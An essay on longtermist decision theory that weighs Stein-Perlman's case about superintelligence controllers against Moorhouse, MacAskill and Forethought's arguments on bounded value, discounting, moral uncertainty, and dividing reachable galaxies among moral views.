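Even without a theory about distant galaxies, people can object to a controller who would ruin the next century on Earth. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that most of the topics he and his colleagues study could matter enormously within our lifetimes. People can therefore have good reason to work on them without accepting that effects over millions of years come first.

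Stein-Perlman is more worried that even nice, generous controllers would ask for the wrong things. This stronger claim does depend on his assumptions. If value levels off at about the scale of Earthly Utopia, a generous controller who delivers it has nearly succeeded. If only existing people count, a generous controller could still fail through an honest mistake, such as treating death at 80 as natural and choosing not to slow ageing.

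The table leaves out the assumption that controllers won't come to want what is best once they have superintelligent advice. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that a surprising number of people who read early drafts expected even a dictator to work out what is valuable and then pursue it. If they were right, alignment would be nearly enough for a great use of superintelligence, however large the universe is.

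Forethought doubts that people would come to agree, whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth is probably so strange that many people would learn it without wanting to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there aren't, there is no single view that people would all reach by reflecting. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which kinds of brain produce wellbeing most efficiently and which experiences are best. This is a good argument against expecting exact agreement, which a linear view probably requires, but a weaker one against expecting rough agreement, which would be enough if value had a low limit.

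### When waiting costs too much

Suppose a controller could either make common-sense utopia permanent today, or wait and get the best feasible future or lose everything. If the utopia is 0.8 times as valuable as the best feasible future, waiting is better only when the risk of losing everything is below 20 per cent. If it is 0.0001 times as valuable, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration of a linear view, waiting is better even when the risk is 99.9 per cent. Someone who thinks value has a low limit therefore has much less reason to wait.

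Discounting can remove the reason to think before choosing. Suppose people start with a 50 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, thinking halves that chance every century, and they get nothing of value until they choose. The first year of thought raises the expected value by about 0.7 per cent, so anyone who discounts at a higher annual rate should choose at once. If superintelligent advice halved the chance of error every decade instead, someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year should wait about 20 years.

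An argument about pausing AI development in the same discussion thread also depends on how fast people would learn while they waited. One participant tentatively suggests that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI can help with the questions people want to study. Another replies that an early pause would make later ones easier to arrange. He also worries that AI may become persuasive before it becomes good at philosophy, in which case waiting for its help could make people's judgement worse.

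Rivals in other galaxies hardly affect the case for waiting. Suppose that if we left now, we would meet expanding civilisations in every direction in 200 million years, with everyone travelling close to the speed of light. If we left a thousand years later, the borders would be about 500 light years closer to us, and we would lose about one part in 130,000 of our region. Human rivals are a greater danger, because people who wait may lose nearby stars to those who leave earlier.

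### Bans that end and lives that stay short

If nobody can control the distant future for long, Earthly Utopia only delays the use of other stars. Suppose its ban on using them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year. The ban would last 10,000 years on average, and by Ord's estimate only about one part in 500,000 of humanity's potential would move out of reach in that time.

In the other cases, the answer partly depends on whether a catastrophe requires losing 50 or 90 per cent of the possible value, the two thresholds that Greaves considers. On the simple exponential curve used earlier, Earthly Utopia loses over half the possible value if value levels off at a scale above 1.44 star systems, and over 90 per cent if the scale is above 9.5. In the earlier case where rivals would supply 40 per cent of the value, the ban would lose 60 per cent, which is a catastrophe only by the 50 per cent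 threshold.

People who care only about those already alive can still accept part of Stein-Perlman's verdict. If Earthly Utopia left lifespans unchanged, people alive today would lose 97 per cent of the years that Bostrom thinks possible. That loss would be a catastrophe by either standard, and it doesn't depend on what happens to the galaxies.

### Trusting today's preferences

Stein-Perlman distrusts present preferences because most people don't care how anyone uses distant matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason for distrust that doesn't depend on scale, so it holds even if value has a low limit. They point out that, according to many moral views, something is gravely wrong with the world as it is. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, cosmopolitans object that millions of children die of preventable diseases, and socialists object to extreme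 inequality. These views can't all be right, but if even one is, people have made a very serious mistake about matters on Earth.

But reflection may not be a better guide. Forethought compares people reflecting on their values to walkers who start from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If each person's views change at random, two people will typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the starting point. On this model, someone who had reflected for a long time would usually prefer the original shared view to another person's conclusions.

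The model leaves out anything that might draw people towards the truth, so it is too pessimistic if good arguments tend to win. But it shows that the case against present preferences is incomplete. Someone who wants to hand the decision to a more reflective group has to show that the group would choose better, not just think for longer.

### Multiplying the chances

The product formula is correct arithmetic on any moral view, as long as success means a great use of aligned superintelligence and each chance is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. But the chance of success is a misleading measure of how well things are likely to go. For someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year, success 200 years from now is worth 14 per cent as much as success today, although the formula counts the two equally. It also counts extinction and a misaligned AI as the same failure. If good rivals exist,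 extinction might leave the matter we can reach to them, while a misaligned AI might take it and waste it.

The formula also treats every use that isn't great as worthless. Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, which tells impartial altruists to concentrate on reducing existential risk, has a similar problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that focusing only on that risk would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. The paper rejects this picture, and Forethought's *Against Maxipok* explains that people could influence which values and institutions become permanent without changing the risk of catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that Bostrom offered the principle only as a rule of thumb, which can be more or less useful but not true or false.

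MacAskill instead multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future if we do. In his example of an 80 per cent chance of survival (*S*) and surviving futures worth 0.1 (*F*), making those futures as good as possible would add 0.72, or 36 times as much as removing all risk to survival. In general the ratio is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*)

so it rises to 361 if *S* is 0.95 and *F* is 0.05. MacAskill once put *F* below 0.01 and now puts it between 0.05 and 0.1. The ratio compares complete solutions, though, and he thinks that improving the futures in which we survive is probably harder than making survival more likely.

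He also warns that the two factors are linked. A world that needs rescuing from extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated, so its future will probably be worse. The same may be true of alignment. Suppose research makes AI aligned in another 10 per cent of possible futures. If the usual chance of a great use is 20 per cent, the chance of success rises by two percentage points under Stein-Perlman's formula. But if the chance of a great use in those additional futures is only 5 per cent, the gain is half a point.

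### Matching the scales of moral views

Someone who is unsure which moral view is right has to weigh the views against one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill's two policies show how much the method matters. The cautious policy gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split evenly between the best feasible future and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future but a 10 per cent chance of the worst. If each view sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, their illustrative figures give these scores:

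| | Unbounded view | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious policy | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 |

The unbounded view favours the ambitious policy, and both bounded views favour the cautious one. The last score is so low because the view without a floor values the worst future at −10,000.

To combine the scores, we have to decide how much a point on one view's scale is worth on another's. The scores alone don't determine this, because multiplying all of one view's scores by 50 wouldn't change what that view recommends. Each method therefore assumes that some difference in value is the same size on different views, and rescales the scores to match. Matching in pairs, for example, assumes that the worst future is equally bad on the unbounded view and the view without a floor. The unbounded view's scores then have to be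 multiplied by 10,000, which raises the ambitious policy's score on that view from 0.6 to 6,000.

The next table averages the three views with equal weight. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| What the views are assumed to agree about | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
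| The gap between the worst and best futures | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| How bad suffering is, and how good happiness is (matching in pairs) | 168 | 1,667 |
| How widely values vary, if the worst future has a 1 in 100 chance | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| How widely values vary, if the worst future has a 1 in 10,000 chance | 0.67 | −2.2 |

The last two rows depend on a guess about how likely each kind of future is. The guess used here is 10 per cent for the best future, 45 per cent for common-sense utopia and 45 per cent for extinction. Using their own guess, Moorhouse and MacAskill put the cautious policy slightly ahead on this method. The two rows show that changing the guess can reverse the result without changing the method.

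The ambitious policy wins in four of the six rows. Nearly all the disagreement between rows comes from its 10 per cent chance of the worst future. If that were a chance of extinction instead, the ambitious policy would win in every row, despite a 30 per cent risk of extinction.

Matching in pairs gives the unbounded view most of the influence, but Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a reason to resist this. Before learning what the universe is like, someone with an unbounded view would most want influence in universes where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. If we divide influence between the views from that position of ignorance, the unbounded view should have very little influence in our universe.

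### Dividing the matter

We wouldn't need to match the scales if the same policy were best on all three views. Suppose we change the cautious policy so that whenever it leads to common-sense utopia, people with linear views also get the other galaxies and use them as well as possible. It would then score about 0.95 on the unbounded view and 0.77 or more on the bounded views, which is higher than both of the original policies on all three.

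Forethought describes a similar bargain, in which a majority with common-sense values turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and a smaller group of total utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies. The utilitarians give up about one 20-billionth of what they could have had, and the majority gives up almost nothing it wants.

In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg imagines stay-at-homes who keep Earth as an idyllic, living world while expansionists go elsewhere. He also suggests dividing the universe by time, so that people who want results soon have it while the stars are shining and more patient people have it trillions of years later, when it is cold and dark. By Ord's figures, stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, so the first group could use all the starlight and still leave almost all the matter for the second.

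Several views that reject Stein-Perlman's assumptions would be satisfied with just as few resources. The table uses figures from earlier sections and a total of 10²¹ reachable stars.

| View | What would give it at least 90 per cent of what it wants | Share of reachable stars |
|---|---|---|
| Value levels off at one star system | 2.3 star systems | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Only existing people count | Every star within 700 light years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
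| Discounting at 1 per cent a year | Every star within 1,000 light years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Value levels off at one galaxy | 2.3 galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Together these shares come to less than a billionth of the stars. Forethought recommends reserving a small share for views that are easily satisfied, since this could secure a near-best future by their standards while taking very little from anyone else. It also expects superintelligence to make such bargains easier by finding trades that people would miss and enforcing contracts between groups that don't trust each other.

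### Obstacles to an agreement

People who hold any of the views in the table would probably want the same nearby stars. There may be enough for everyone, but conflict is much harder to avoid between people with linear views, who each want all the matter they can get. If two such groups split the universe, each gets half of what it wants. They could do better with what Forethought calls a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each group thought the hybrid was 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, each would get 80 per cent of what it wants instead of 50. But if each thought the hybrid was only 1 per cent as good, they would do better to split the matter.

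Forethought thinks the second case is more likely, because people with linear views probably each want something very specific. People with similar views may even find it harder to trade than people with very different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and they can't worship both at once. Either could more easily trade with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment.

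Supporters of a linear view might therefore get little more than the share they start with. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people with linear preferences of any kind will be about ten times their share of the population. If one person in 100 is altruistic and everyone has equal resources, altruists would hold about a tenth of the matter that goes to people with linear preferences. To hold half, they would need to make up at least one in 20 of the population and agree with one another. The rest might go to people who want galaxies as collector's items or as sites for shrines to themselves. Greater wealth may not make such people more generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires now give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn in a year.

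The views that are easiest to satisfy thus gain the most from agreement. Forethought concludes that if people could prevent destructive threats, trade would achieve a mostly-great future on every view except linear ones. Stein-Perlman's own view is linear.

Threats could spoil the bargain for almost everyone. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. If people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out such threats and use the rest perfectly, the future is worth 0.98 if bad things count as much as good ones. If bad things count ten times as much, it is worth 0.89, just short of near-best. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth less than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources to people who do.

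Even a small risk of this kind brings back the problem of matching scales. If the improved cautious policy had a 1 per cent chance of the worst future, and its chance of utopia were 1 percentage point lower, its score on the view without a floor would fall from 0.77 to about −99. It would still be better than the original policy on the unbounded view, but not on either bounded view.

Some people also object to what others do with their own share. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who welcome radically different successors, perhaps including AI systems. The first group can accept a division if it merely thinks an inhuman civilisation is worthless, since it can ignore what happens in the other group's galaxies. But if it thinks such a civilisation is an atrocity, having galaxies of its own does not make up for one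 existing elsewhere.

Other objectors face the same difficulty to different degrees. People who mainly want to prevent suffering might accept settlement if everyone agreed not to create minds that suffer, and the settlers might give up little by agreeing. But mostly satisfying people who want the whole universe left wild would require the settlers to give up most of what they want.

A majority might also forbid things that only a minority values. Forethought compares this to bans on psychedelic drugs, which most people don't miss but some value highly. If a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for the best moral views.

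The timing of a bargain also matters. If people bargained now, many would be content with goods they could soon have enough of, so they might give up claims to distant galaxies for little in return. Once they were very rich, they might want more galaxies for their own sake. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, which may make them more willing to accept a fair procedure. These are reasons to bargain early, but they conflict with Stein-Perlman's advice to postpone irreversible choices. An early agreement could settle only the shares and let each group decide later how to use its own, but the division itself would still be irreversible.
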